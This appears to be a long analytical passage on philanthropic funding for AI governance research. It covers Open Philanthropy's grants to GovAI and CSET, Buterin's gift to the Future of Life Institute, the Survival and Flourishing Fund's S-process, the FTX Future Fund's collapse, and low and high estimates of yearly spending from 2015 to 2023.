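| Early 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $116,000 | General support |
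| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $600,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | General support, over two years |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $441,613 | Field-building |
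| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,800,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $756,000 | Includes a matching pledge |

Open Philanthropy's awards in the table add up to $15.8 million, more than 80 percent of which was general support. This total is a minimum, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions another award from the month before without giving its size.

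Tallinn funded both Survival and Flourishing Fund awards in the table. The first went to Effective Ventures, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. The second went directly to GovAI's new American charity. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists it as $60,000 plus $696,000 that included money from a matching pledge.

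The date of an award does not always show when GovAI received the money. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists the May 2023 grant as $3 million, a figure updated in July 2024. An earlier version of the page, from Open Philanthropy, listed $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, so half of the grant was added later.

Open Philanthropy also moved from occasional large awards to frequent ones, making awards in five different months between October 2024 and June 2025. In spring 2024, GovAI expected Open Philanthropy to commit to covering most of its expenses for two years, with room for growth. The later awards may be instalments of that commitment, but the grant pages do not identify them as such, and only one page, Open Philanthropy (2024), specifies a two-year term. If the other awards were decided separately, GovAI's funding was less secure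 than the total suggests.

### How much came from the largest funder?

According to its 2023 accounts, GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations that year, some of them new and some from earlier commitments. Its large donors were Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. Small donors gave more than $100,000. GovAI does not publish how much each donor gave in a given year, so the accounts allow only a rough estimate of each donor's share.

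The simplest way to estimate Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's 2023 income is to divide the May 2023 award by the total of $4.2 million. The share is 71 percent if the award was $3 million and 36 percent if it was $1.5 million. Neither figure includes the two-year grant of December 2021. If GovAI used half of that grant in 2022 and half in 2023, it supplied another $1.27 million of the 2023 income.

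| Open Philanthropy money counted towards 2023 | Sum | Share of $4.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 award, as of March 2024 | $1.50 million | 36% |
| May 2023 award, as of July 2024 | $3.00 million | 71% |
| March 2024 figure, plus half the December 2021 grant | $2.77 million | 66% |
| July 2024 figure, plus half the December 2021 grant | $4.27 million | 102% |
| Eight months' share of the July 2024 figure over two years, plus half the December 2021 grant | $2.27 million | 54% |

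A share of 102 percent is impossible, so some of the $3 million must have been for later years. The May award has no stated term, and the figures in the last row are based on an assumed term of two years. Open Philanthropy's share was most likely between 54 and 66 percent, though it would be lower if GovAI saved much of the first $1.5 million for 2024.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives expenses for 2025 but not income. Open Philanthropy's awards in February and June 2025 came to $6.2 million, or 52 percent of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year. Adding half of the two-year award from November 2024 raises the share to 54 percent. The May 2025 award, whose amount is unknown, would raise it further, but some of the money may have been for 2026.

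The dates of grants matter less when several years are combined. GovAI spent $21.9 million from 2023 to 2025. Open Philanthropy's awards from May 2023 to June 2025, plus half of its December 2021 grant, came to $14 million, or 64 percent of that. Open Philanthropy therefore probably paid for somewhat more than half of GovAI's work, and perhaps two-thirds.

GovAI has tried to reduce this dependence. In spring 2024 it said it would hire a full-time fundraiser that year, and a year later it said the same for 2025. Its report on 2025 lists more than a dozen people who joined the operations staff or took on new roles there, but none as a fundraiser. GovAI's donors in those two years also included Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and an individual, Frank Batten IV. But its budget tripled between 2023 and 2025, so other donors had to give three times as much to maintain their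 share. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest known award to GovAI, $756,000, equalled only 6 percent of a year's spending.

### What the money paid for

A growing part of GovAI's work was training, which Open Philanthropy had named as a purpose of its December 2021 grant. GovAI's main programme brings in people new to AI governance for three months to do a supervised research project and meet others in the field. It had 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 81 in 2025 (the director gives 74 in the same report). Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025.

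Lennart Heim's career is the kind of result Open Philanthropy hoped for. He joined the centre as a fellow with limited experience, then became a visiting scholar and later a staff researcher. Within two years of his arrival, officials were regularly asking for his advice on how to govern AI through computing power. He left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funds.

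GovAI reports that about 60 percent of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year. These results are encouraging, but GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200 in 2025, and applicants this strong might well have found good jobs without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

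The research team also grew, from 11 to 17 people in 2025. General support made it easier for GovAI to take up new subjects. In 2023 it hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher to focus on how automation affects workers, a problem Karnofsky had given low priority in 2016. By 2025 GovAI's work included a trial of AI tools for legal work and a comparison of the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It also continued to study the risks of the most advanced systems, such as the chance that they could help someone start an epidemic.

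The Centre needs still more money for its 2026 plans, which include a new office in Washington, about 100 fellows and a research team 25 to 50 percent larger.

### Which money GovAI refuses

In its conflict-of-interest policy, written before it left Effective Ventures, GovAI acknowledges that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI says it does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations and will refuse any donation that "might compromise the independence or accuracy of our work".

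The first rule is clear and useful because GovAI studies how governments should regulate AI companies. But the rule only says "currently", so researchers who think a company might become a donor later have some reason to treat it leniently now. A permanent ban would remove that reason. The second rule depends on GovAI's own judgement of each donor, and outsiders cannot check how well GovAI applies it to the anonymous donors who made large gifts in 2023 and 2024.

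GovAI had close ties to AI companies even though they did not fund it. Dafoe chaired its advisory board while he worked at DeepMind, and left the board in the 2024 reorganisation. Under GovAI's policy, people with moderate or strong conflicts of interest must withdraw from a decision, and those with strong conflicts must also not share their opinions on it. GovAI also gives AI companies feedback on their safety policies. In its report on 2023, it announced the departures of three core staff, two of whom went to Anthropic.

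The policy sets no limit on how much may come from one foundation. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was on the advisory board until 2024. Of the five directors GovAI named in its next report, three worked at institutions that Open Philanthropy supported: Helen Toner at CSET, Tasha McCauley at RAND and Toby Ord at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Few people on the board were therefore well placed to judge the main funder impartially. This is not evidence of improper influence, and experienced directors with no such connection would be hard to find in this field.

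### Open Philanthropy pays for governance research at Oxford again

In March 2025, eleven months after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 to Oxford for a new programme in technical AI governance. The grant was worth about $5.4 million over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The programme supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics whose technical work can help people govern AI. Such work includes developing ways to identify AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so that people can tell who is responsible for an agent's actions.

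The host is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It shares a name with James Martin, whose gift paid for the institute's first years, and it was not part of the philosophy faculty's troubled history with the institute. Open Philanthropy evidently still thought Oxford was a good place for this research, even though much of its 2018 award to the institute had gone unspent.

The new grant is much smaller than that award and more narrowly defined than most of GovAI's funding. It provides about £1.1 million ($1.4 million) a year, or 11 percent of what GovAI spent in 2025. But its stated term is four years, long enough for a doctoral student to complete a degree, while the longest stated term among GovAI's grants was two years. Unlike GovAI, a university can also award that degree.

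A month later, GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London, where it expected to find more potential staff and be closer to officials and other nonprofits.

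## New donors and the FTX collapse, 2021 to 2023

GovAI relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, but in 2021 and 2022 it and similar groups seemed likely to have other large funders to approach soon. Cryptocurrency prices had risen quickly, and several people who had become rich from the rise were worried about advanced AI.

### Vitalik Buterin's tokens

In May 2021 Buterin gave away large amounts of "meme tokens", cryptocurrencies that trade mostly on jokes and publicity. The creators of one, Shiba Inu, had sent him a large share of all its coins unasked. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he transferred more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other tokens to a Covid relief fund in India. Their estimated value was $1.2 billion, but only on paper, because selling trillions of coins would push the price down.

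The Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 grant competition with Musk's money, received a similar gift from Buterin. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, nearly 1,400 times the total for 2020. Buterin's tokens made up about $665 million of this, and people often quote that figure as the size of the gift. But the institute reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold that year. If the whole loss was on the tokens, their sale raised about $540 million.

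The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022, according to its accounts. It lost $150.8 million on investments and granted $372.7 million to other charities. At least half of the grant money went to two new organisations with close ties to the institute. The Future of Life Foundation received $25 million, according to Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits. The Lightcone Foundation received $162.6 million.

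Siviq, another site that republishes tax filings, shows that Lightcone had no employees in 2022 and that all four of its directors were also directors of the institute. Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund and ended the year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities.

Lightcone now pays for most of the Future of Life Institute's work. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that Lightcone gave it $45.2 million that year, or 99 percent of its revenue. The table combines these accounts with those for 2022 and the institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024.

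| Year | Contributions received | Grants to charities | Other programmes | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $372.7 million | $5.1 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million | $6.1 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million | $8.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $26.7 million | $17.6 million | $4.3 million |

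The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, but it is spending the money faster than most endowed institutions would. Lightcone's 2025 grant equalled 31 percent of what it held at the end of 2022. Lightcone could not make grants of that size for many years without very good investment returns or other funding.

### From volunteers to lobbyists

In 2020 the Future of Life Institute spent $468,809 and reported no salaries. By 2024 it had 29 employees, and it now has offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

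Much of the Future of Life Institute's work is AI governance practice. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also runs a website about the European Union's AI Act, and Kindora's profile for grant seekers, *Future of Life Institute*, lists $120,000 it gave to The Future Society for advocacy around the law. According to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the institute also wants Germany to start negotiations on a treaty banning weapons that operate outside meaningful human control.

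According to Siviq, in 2024 the institute spent almost $1.6 million on policy work in Europe, $1.1 million on one communications firm and $277,827 on lobbying fees. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than it spent on payroll.

It also kept funding research, though not all of it was on AI governance. The fellowships it named after Buterin support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study how to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and a separate fellowship supports doctoral students of AI governance in the United States and China. Its 2024 grants included $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk, and $15,000 each to two groups for research on the design of global institutions. Other grants that year supported research on nuclear war and biodiversity conservation. So far, Buterin's gift has probably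 done more for AI policy campaigns than for research on which policies would work.

The Future of Life Institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from governments or AI companies. In *Finances*, it credits his gift with helping to guarantee its independence. That seems right, since a group that depended on annual grants might have hesitated to call for a pause in AI development. But this independence also means no outside funder regularly asks whether the institute is spending its money well. The institute's executive director sits on the board of Lightcone, its main source of income.

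### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

Tallinn, who is also on the institute's board, finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019. According to Fortune (2020), he invested his money from Skype in other European start-ups, including DeepMind, and was worth an estimated $900 million in 2019.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several people judge applications separately, then combines their judgements with software. In the first half of 2021 it had six of these "recommenders" and two funders, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, according to its *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021).

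The recommenders first declare conflicts of interest and agree who will investigate which applicants. Each recommender then draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, because an organisation pays for its most important work first. The recommenders discuss their curves and revise them.

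The funders also draw curves, which show how much they value deferring to each recommender, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. The software uses both sets of curves to simulate how the recommenders would divide the money if a funder delegated it to them. The fund calls this the "S-process", for "simulation process". The funder sees the result and makes the final decision.

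In a simplified example, a funder has $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Ana thinks a small group that studies treaties would do 10 units of good per dollar with its first $100,000 and no good with anything beyond that, while a training course would do 5 units per dollar. Ben rates the treaty group at zero and the course at 6. If a committee averaged their scores, the course would get 5.5 and the treaty group 5, so all the money would go to the course. In the simulation, each recommender directs half the money. Ana gives $100,000 to the treaty group and $50,000 to the course, and Ben gives his $150,000 to the course.

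The Survival and Flourishing Fund prefers projects that at least one recommender is excited about to projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2021-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2020). Karnofsky had the same preference at Open Philanthropy, but applicants there needed the support of a particular staff member. Applicants to the fund can find a supporter among several recommenders, and the group of recommenders changes.

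The method works less well for projects that might do harm. If Ben thought the treaty group would make war more likely, he could try to persuade Ana or the funder, but he would have no automatic veto. One optimist can therefore get a project funded even if most of the group thinks it is dangerous. This is a concern in AI governance because it can be hard to tell whether a project will do good or harm.

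The fund gave about $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023. Its median AI safety grant is $100,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Its governance recipients in 2023 included GovAI, AI Impacts ($341,000) and the Campaign for Responsible AI ($250,000). The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to Granted AI, a grants listing.

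Tallinn seems to have become more open to near-term concerns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round for Tallinn with twelve recommenders and separate tracks for fairness and freedom. The fairness recommenders included Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher whose work is closer to the concerns of the public-interest foundations.

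### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give on a much larger scale. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It aimed to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI, pandemic prevention and other causes.

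The FTX Future Fund also tried a quicker form of regranting, giving more than 100 people their own budgets from which to recommend grants. Its staff screened these recommendations mainly for serious problems. A researcher who knew a regrantor could get money without waiting for a funding round. But the method relied heavily on personal networks, and regrantors had less need to defend their choices to others than recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund did.

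Between February and August 2022 the Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. The amount for AI policy is hard to separate from the rest, but several of the largest awards were for technical work, such as $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. A smaller award gave AI Impacts $250,000 to survey experts on when AI would outperform people. The fund probably affected AI governance groups more through the money they expected than through the money it paid them. Donors and researchers had begun to plan for hundreds of millions of dollars a year for work on long-term risks.

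In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Some recipients lost grants they had been promised, and others worried that they would have to return money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing. They can look back two years or more for payments they consider fraudulent transfers. A charity may have to return such a payment even if it did nothing wrong, because it usually gave the company nothing of equal value in exchange. A small group that had spent its grant on salaries could therefore owe money it no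 longer had.

Effective Ventures, then GovAI's fiscal sponsor, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The collapse could therefore affect a sponsor's finances even when a project it housed had not depended on FTX.

### Who could still get money in 2023

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to its long-term causes in November 2022. It lifted the pause in January 2023 but set a higher standard for grants, because the Future Fund was gone and Open Philanthropy's donors had lost assets in value. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them quicker decisions. AI Impacts, a Future Fund recipient, received a grant from Tallinn's fund in 2023, though this may not have replaced the earlier award.

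Established governance groups got through the year fairly well. The Future Fund had not been among GovAI's known funders, and GovAI kept growing with Open Philanthropy's support. After FTX collapsed, Tallinn was these groups' main alternative to Open Philanthropy. His fund spent about $30 million on AI safety that year, roughly two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent.

Newcomers to the field had a harder time getting funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant was about $25,000, often supported individuals and people changing careers. In September 2023 it estimated a shortfall of $450,000 a month. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022 but was moving from direct support to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Tallinn largely financed, had about $5 million for about 600 applications,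 or roughly $8,300 each. Lightspeed and three other new grantmakers together committed less than $10 million for the year, and some of that was not new money.

Competition for funding would have grown even without the FTX collapse, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the same month, had brought many more people into the field. The number of applications therefore doesn't prove that funders rejected good projects. But Open Philanthropy had explicitly raised its standard, and the Long-Term Future Fund could not pay for all the work it wanted to support.

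A shortage of staff also limited grantmaking. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra described all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams, including the governance team, as quite understaffed. They could not evaluate every plausible grant, so an unknown applicant might be rejected because nobody had time to look into the proposal. The Future Fund's more than 100 regrantors had been one answer to that problem, and Open Philanthropy could not replace them simply by spending more.

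## How much philanthropies spent, 2015 to 2023

Nobody publishes a yearly total for philanthropic spending on AI governance research. Estimating one from grant databases, tax filings and recipients' accounts requires deciding which grants to include, how much of each to count, and which year to assign it to. These choices greatly affect the total. One published figure for governance grants in 2022 is $10.3 million, but Open Philanthropy's awards alone came to $29.6 million that year if research on trends in AI counts as governance.

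### Which grants count

Two recipients account for about half of that $29.6 million. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI and their effects, and in June almost $2 million for Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Neither grant was for studying laws or institutions, but Muehlhauser had judged an earlier MIT grant, for work by Neil Thompson, to be more than 90 percent governance, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how AI might develop before choosing policies to support. Without MIT and Epoch, the 2022 total is $14.3 million.

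Funders' own labels are an unreliable guide to AI governance spending. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, Open Philanthropy's website listed 107 grants under risks from advanced AI, but the downloadable version of the same database gave that label to only three. The label also covers technical safety research, so even in the longer list, governance grants have to be identified by hand.

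The estimates below include practice as well as research, so they overstate spending on research. Three of the 12 awards that make up the $29.6 million paid to train policymakers or place fellows in policy jobs. Those three came to $5.1 million, or 17 percent. An estimate of research alone would be mostly guesswork, because many other recipients do both research and practice. CSET, for example, pays for both from the same grants, and no public record divides its budget between them.

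Mixed grants raise a similar problem. Muehlhauser classified 22 of Open Philanthropy's first 37 governance-related grants as more than 90 percent governance, four as 35 to 90 percent, and 11 as less than 35 percent. The governance share of the money in the last group could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. General support is especially hard to divide because the funder has not said what the money is for, so the split has to be guessed from the recipient's work. Muehlhauser put the $30 million for OpenAI in the 35 to 90 percent group, while a later dataset lists all of it as technical safety.

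Misclassifying a few large grants can cause a bigger error than omitting hundreds of small ones. The sizes of Open Philanthropy's AI grants are consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most grants are fairly small and a few are very large. Misclassifying the $30 million OpenAI grant, for example, causes an error 50 times as large as overlooking twenty $30,000 grants, which total $600,000.

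### When to count a grant, and how often

Databases usually list a grant in the year the funder approved it, but the recipient may spend it over several years. The Ford Foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study Louis Bamberger and Mrs Felix Fuld Foundation* records $200,000 for a working group on AI policy, approved in November 2023 for work from October 2023 to September 2025. The full amount counts toward 2023 by award date, but only $25,000 would if the grant were spread evenly over the two years.

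Award dates show when a funder made its decisions. Spending is usually more interesting because it shows how much work the field could do in a given year, but few recipients publish it, and spreading each award evenly over its term gives only a rough estimate. Awards can also change later, as when Good Ventures updated the amount of GovAI's 2023 grant in July 2024.

Regranted money is easy to count twice. Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which used it to make its own grants. It also supplied $5 million of a $20 million safety research programme at the National Science Foundation, so adding the two organisations' totals would count that $5 million twice. The same problem arises in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, with money that Coefficient Giving donated to BlueDot, a training organisation. Buterin's gift is the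 most extreme case, because adding up tax filings could count the same dollars when the Future of Life Institute received them, when it passed them to the Lightcone Foundation and when Lightcone sent some of them back.

To avoid double counting, a total should include money at only one point in the funding chain. For the institute's 2015 competition, that means counting the awards to researchers and leaving out Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 contribution, which helped fund those awards.

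Some funding came from anonymous donors, including a large donor to GovAI in 2023 and donors who gave Horizon millions of dollars through donor-advised funds. Estimates can include this money only if the recipient publishes accounts, and the amount left out is unknown.

### What others have estimated

The earliest careful estimate is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post first published by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It covers organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Its figures for AI strategy, the category closest to governance research, are $0.80 million for 2014, $0.93 million for 2015, $1.50 million for 2016 and a forecast $2.14 million for 2017.

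These are estimates of spending rather than awards. For the Future of Life Institute's grants, the study assumed that researchers spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, the study counted a share of its spending based on its projects. It listed the Oxford-Cambridge strategic research centre once, under the Future of Humanity Institute, although the money had come from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

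By these figures, strategy's share of AI safety spending fell from 46 percent in 2014 to 23 percent in 2016, because technical research grew faster. The yearly sums are imprecise, since they imply that strategy spending grew by 61 percent in 2016, while the accompanying text gives about 20 percent.

The study left out near-term AI policy. It mentioned a new $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab with unspecified plans, apparently the joint ethics fund that Omidyar, Hoffman and Knight had just announced. That sum was more than twice all the AI safety spending the study found for 2014 to 2016. Its totals therefore give a very incomplete picture of funding for work on issues such as bias or self-driving cars.

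A dataset compiled in 2026 gives a longer series, based on itemised grants, each a specific sum from a specific funder. In this series, governance funding rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million the year after. It then jumps to $10.3 million for 2022 and reaches $18.4 million for 2023. The compiler presents this 46-fold rise over five years as an explosion of interest after ChatGPT.

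The rise is partly due to incomplete records. The dataset itemises only 79 grants across all funders and all kinds of AI safety work, fewer than Open Philanthropy alone had made by 2022. Its 2018 figure is about the size of one grant, the $429,770 for Dafoe's research at Oxford, but Muehlhauser lists two more grants that year that were almost entirely for governance, to the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. The 2020 figure is also too low. Five awards that year, to GovAI, Stanford, the World Economic Forum and the Wilson Center (twice), total about $1.7 million, and Muehlhauser lists nine others.

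The 2023 figure may depend on very few recipients. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in two gifts that year. If the dataset includes both, they make up 87 percent of its 2023 governance total and account for most of the apparent sharp increase.

A third estimate, updated in January 2025, covers grants for AI safety as a whole. It lists $46 million for Open Philanthropy in 2023, $30 million for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million in total. It excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. It also includes a separate estimate of $32 million a year in corporate spending on safety teams at AI companies, based on staff numbers and likely pay.

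The 2026 dataset records $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, or $43 million with governance included. That total is close to the $46 million that the broader count attributes to Open Philanthropy alone, so the governance series probably covers little of Tallinn's giving.

Estimates differ even for a single funder. The 2026 dataset gives $176.8 million for Open Philanthropy using itemised grants, or $304.5 million using the organisation's yearly totals, while the broader count gives $336 million. For the FTX Future Fund, the dataset lists $18.7 million in named AI safety grants, and the broader count estimates $32 million. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the organisation's yearly awards from 2015 to 2021 and found an increase of about $9 million a year after inflation. But the line explained only 42 percent of the variation, and a single large award can greatly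 change a year's total. With only seven data points, the trend could easily have been chance.

### Spreading the Georgetown award over five years

The largest such award was the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019 to launch CSET. Spread evenly from 2019 to 2023, the award comes to $11 million a year, more than seven times the 2026 dataset's figure for all governance grants in 2020.

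Adding $11 million for CSET to the 2020 figure of $1.5 million does not double-count any money, because $1.5 million is too small to include even one year's share of CSET's award. The dataset's compiler describes the award as the largest governance grant of 2014 to 2019, so it belongs in the governance category, but the published governance series skips 2019. The award must therefore either fall entirely in 2019 or be missing from the series. For 2019, the $11 million should replace any entry for CSET rather than be added to it.

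| Year | Dataset's governance figure | CSET's share of the 2019 award | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million | – | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | Not given | $11 million | At least $11 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | $11 million | $12.5 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $11 million | $14.6 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | $11 million | $21.3 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | $11 million | $29.4 million |

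In the original series, governance funding grew 12-fold between 2020 and 2023. Counting CSET's money in the years when it was probably spent reduces that growth to 2.4-fold and puts the largest jump in 2019, well before ChatGPT's release.

An even spread is still inaccurate, because a think tank that had just opened is unlikely to have spent $11 million in its first year. The table also still lists the other grants by award date, which overstates the 2023 total if some of that money was for 2024.

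Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a further $38.9 million, spread over three years, in August. Each award is larger than the dataset's $3.6 million figure for 2021, so neither can be included in it. The two awards total $46.9 million, more than the $42 million reported at the time, and bring Open Philanthropy's support since 2019 to $101.9 million rather than $97 million. CSET expected this money to sustain it through 2025. If it spent $11 million in each of its first two years, it had $79.9 million left for the next five, or about $16 million a year.

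### A low and a high estimate for each year

The same method can produce a range for every year. The estimates below count money in the year it was spent where possible, and exclude government money and companies' spending on their own safety teams. They classify money by who gave it, so CSET counts under the catastrophic-risk funders even though it does security research.

For those funders, the low estimate uses AI Impacts' strategy figures from 2015 to 2017. For 2018 it adds the Oxford grant for Dafoe, a third of the three-year grant to UCLA's law school and the last 32 percent of the Future of Life Institute's governance awards. For 2019 it adds CSET's $11 million and another third of the UCLA grant. From 2020 it adds CSET's $11 million to the 2026 dataset, assuming that recipients spent half of each year's awards in the same year and half in the next.

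The high estimate includes mixed grants, funders that the dataset largely misses and more of Open Philanthropy's awards. Its assumptions are as follows:

- **Early research grants.** Researchers spent a tenth of the Future of Life Institute's governance awards in 2015. In 2016 and 2017, the estimate adds the ten awards other than the Oxford-Cambridge centre to AI Impacts' figures, using AI Impacts' spending schedule. For 2017 it also adds the Yale grant and a third of UCLA's.
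- **Mixed grants.** Governance received 90 percent of OpenAI's $10 million a year from 2017 to 2019, and 35 percent of the money committed to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, spread over three years from that July.
- **CSET.** It spent $11 million a year in 2019 and 2020 and $16 million a year afterwards.
- **Open Philanthropy's other awards.** The nine awards of unknown size in 2020 were as large on average as the five known ones, which gives $4.8 million. The 2021 figure is the dataset's $3.6 million. The 2022 figure is $20.7 million, with MIT's award spread over three years. The 2023 figure is $42.2 million, for RAND, Horizon, Epoch, GovAI and the second year of MIT's award.
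- **Tallinn and FTX.** Governance received 43 percent of their AI safety grants, the share the dataset implies for 2023. Tallinn's fund gave $5.5 million, $19.4 million and $18.1 million to all causes from 2020 to 2022, and half of that went to AI safety. FTX paid out the full $32 million in 2022.
- **The Future of Life Institute's own programmes.** All of this spending counts, at $5.1 million in 2022 and $6.1 million in 2023.

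The second pair of columns adds ethics and security grants from other funders. Both estimates begin with MacArthur's 2014 grant of $400,000 to Data & Society, spread over 2015 and 2016. From 2017 to 2021, the low estimate includes half of the joint ethics fund's $23.3 million, because some of the fund's projects had little to do with governance. It also includes the remaining $7.9 million that MacArthur and Ford gave to AI Now, Data & Society and the Partnership on AI, spread over 2017 to 2023.

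For security, both estimates use about $1 million a year from 2020 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million for two years from November 2019 and renewed the grant in March 2022 with $3 million for three years.

The high estimate counts the joint ethics fund in full and adds $1.5 million a year for the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge. It keeps MacArthur's grants but replaces Ford's with $3.5 million a year, a quarter of Ford's technology budget. That figure is meant to cover Ford and all the foundations whose grants nobody has added up. For 2022 and 2023, the estimate also includes $5 million a year from Schmidt's AI2050 programme, a fifth of the programme's funding. The shares used for Ford and AI2050 are both guesses.

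A dagger marks figures that rest mainly on guesswork about a grant's purpose or timing. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Catastrophic-risk funders, low | Catastrophic-risk funders, high | With ethics and security, low | With ethics and security, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.9 | 1.2 † | 1.1 | 1.4 † |
| 2016 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2017 | 2.1 † | 12 † | 5.6 † | 23 † |
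| 2018 | 1.8 | 12 † | 5.3 † | 22 † |
| 2019 | 12 † | 22 † | 15 † | 32 † |
| 2020 | 12 | 18 † | 16 † | 30 † |
| 2021 | 14 | 24 † | 18 † | 36 † |
| 2022 | 18 | 59 † | 20 † | 71 † |
| 2023 | 25 | 77 † | 27 † | 89 † |
| **2015–2023** | **86** | **228** | **110** | **307** |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

The high figures for 2022 and 2023 are probably well above the truth. They are based on the assumptions that Tallinn and FTX gave as large a share of their funding to governance as Open Philanthropy did, although several of FTX's largest awards were for technical work, and that RAND and Horizon spent their 2023 awards within the year. They also include fellowships and public campaigns that few people would call research. The low figures are probably closer for research alone, though they also include some spending on training and advice.

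The estimates in the ethics columns are the least reliable. The joint fund published enough to allow a decent estimate, but the foundations' separate grants are scattered over programmes on journalism, civil rights and the internet. The two low estimates differ little after 2021 mostly because few of those grants have been compiled, so the small difference does not show that public-interest foundations became less interested.

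### Which conclusions depend on the definition

In every column, philanthropies spent no more than about $2 million a year on AI governance research before 2017. The lowest estimate for 2023 is more than ten times the highest for 2016, so spending rose sharply under any reasonable treatment of mixed grants and award dates.

Open Philanthropy was also the largest single funder in every year from 2019 to 2023. The $11 million for CSET makes up at least a third of every estimate for 2019 and 2020. A funder with different priorities could have made the field very different in those years by giving that one grant to another recipient.

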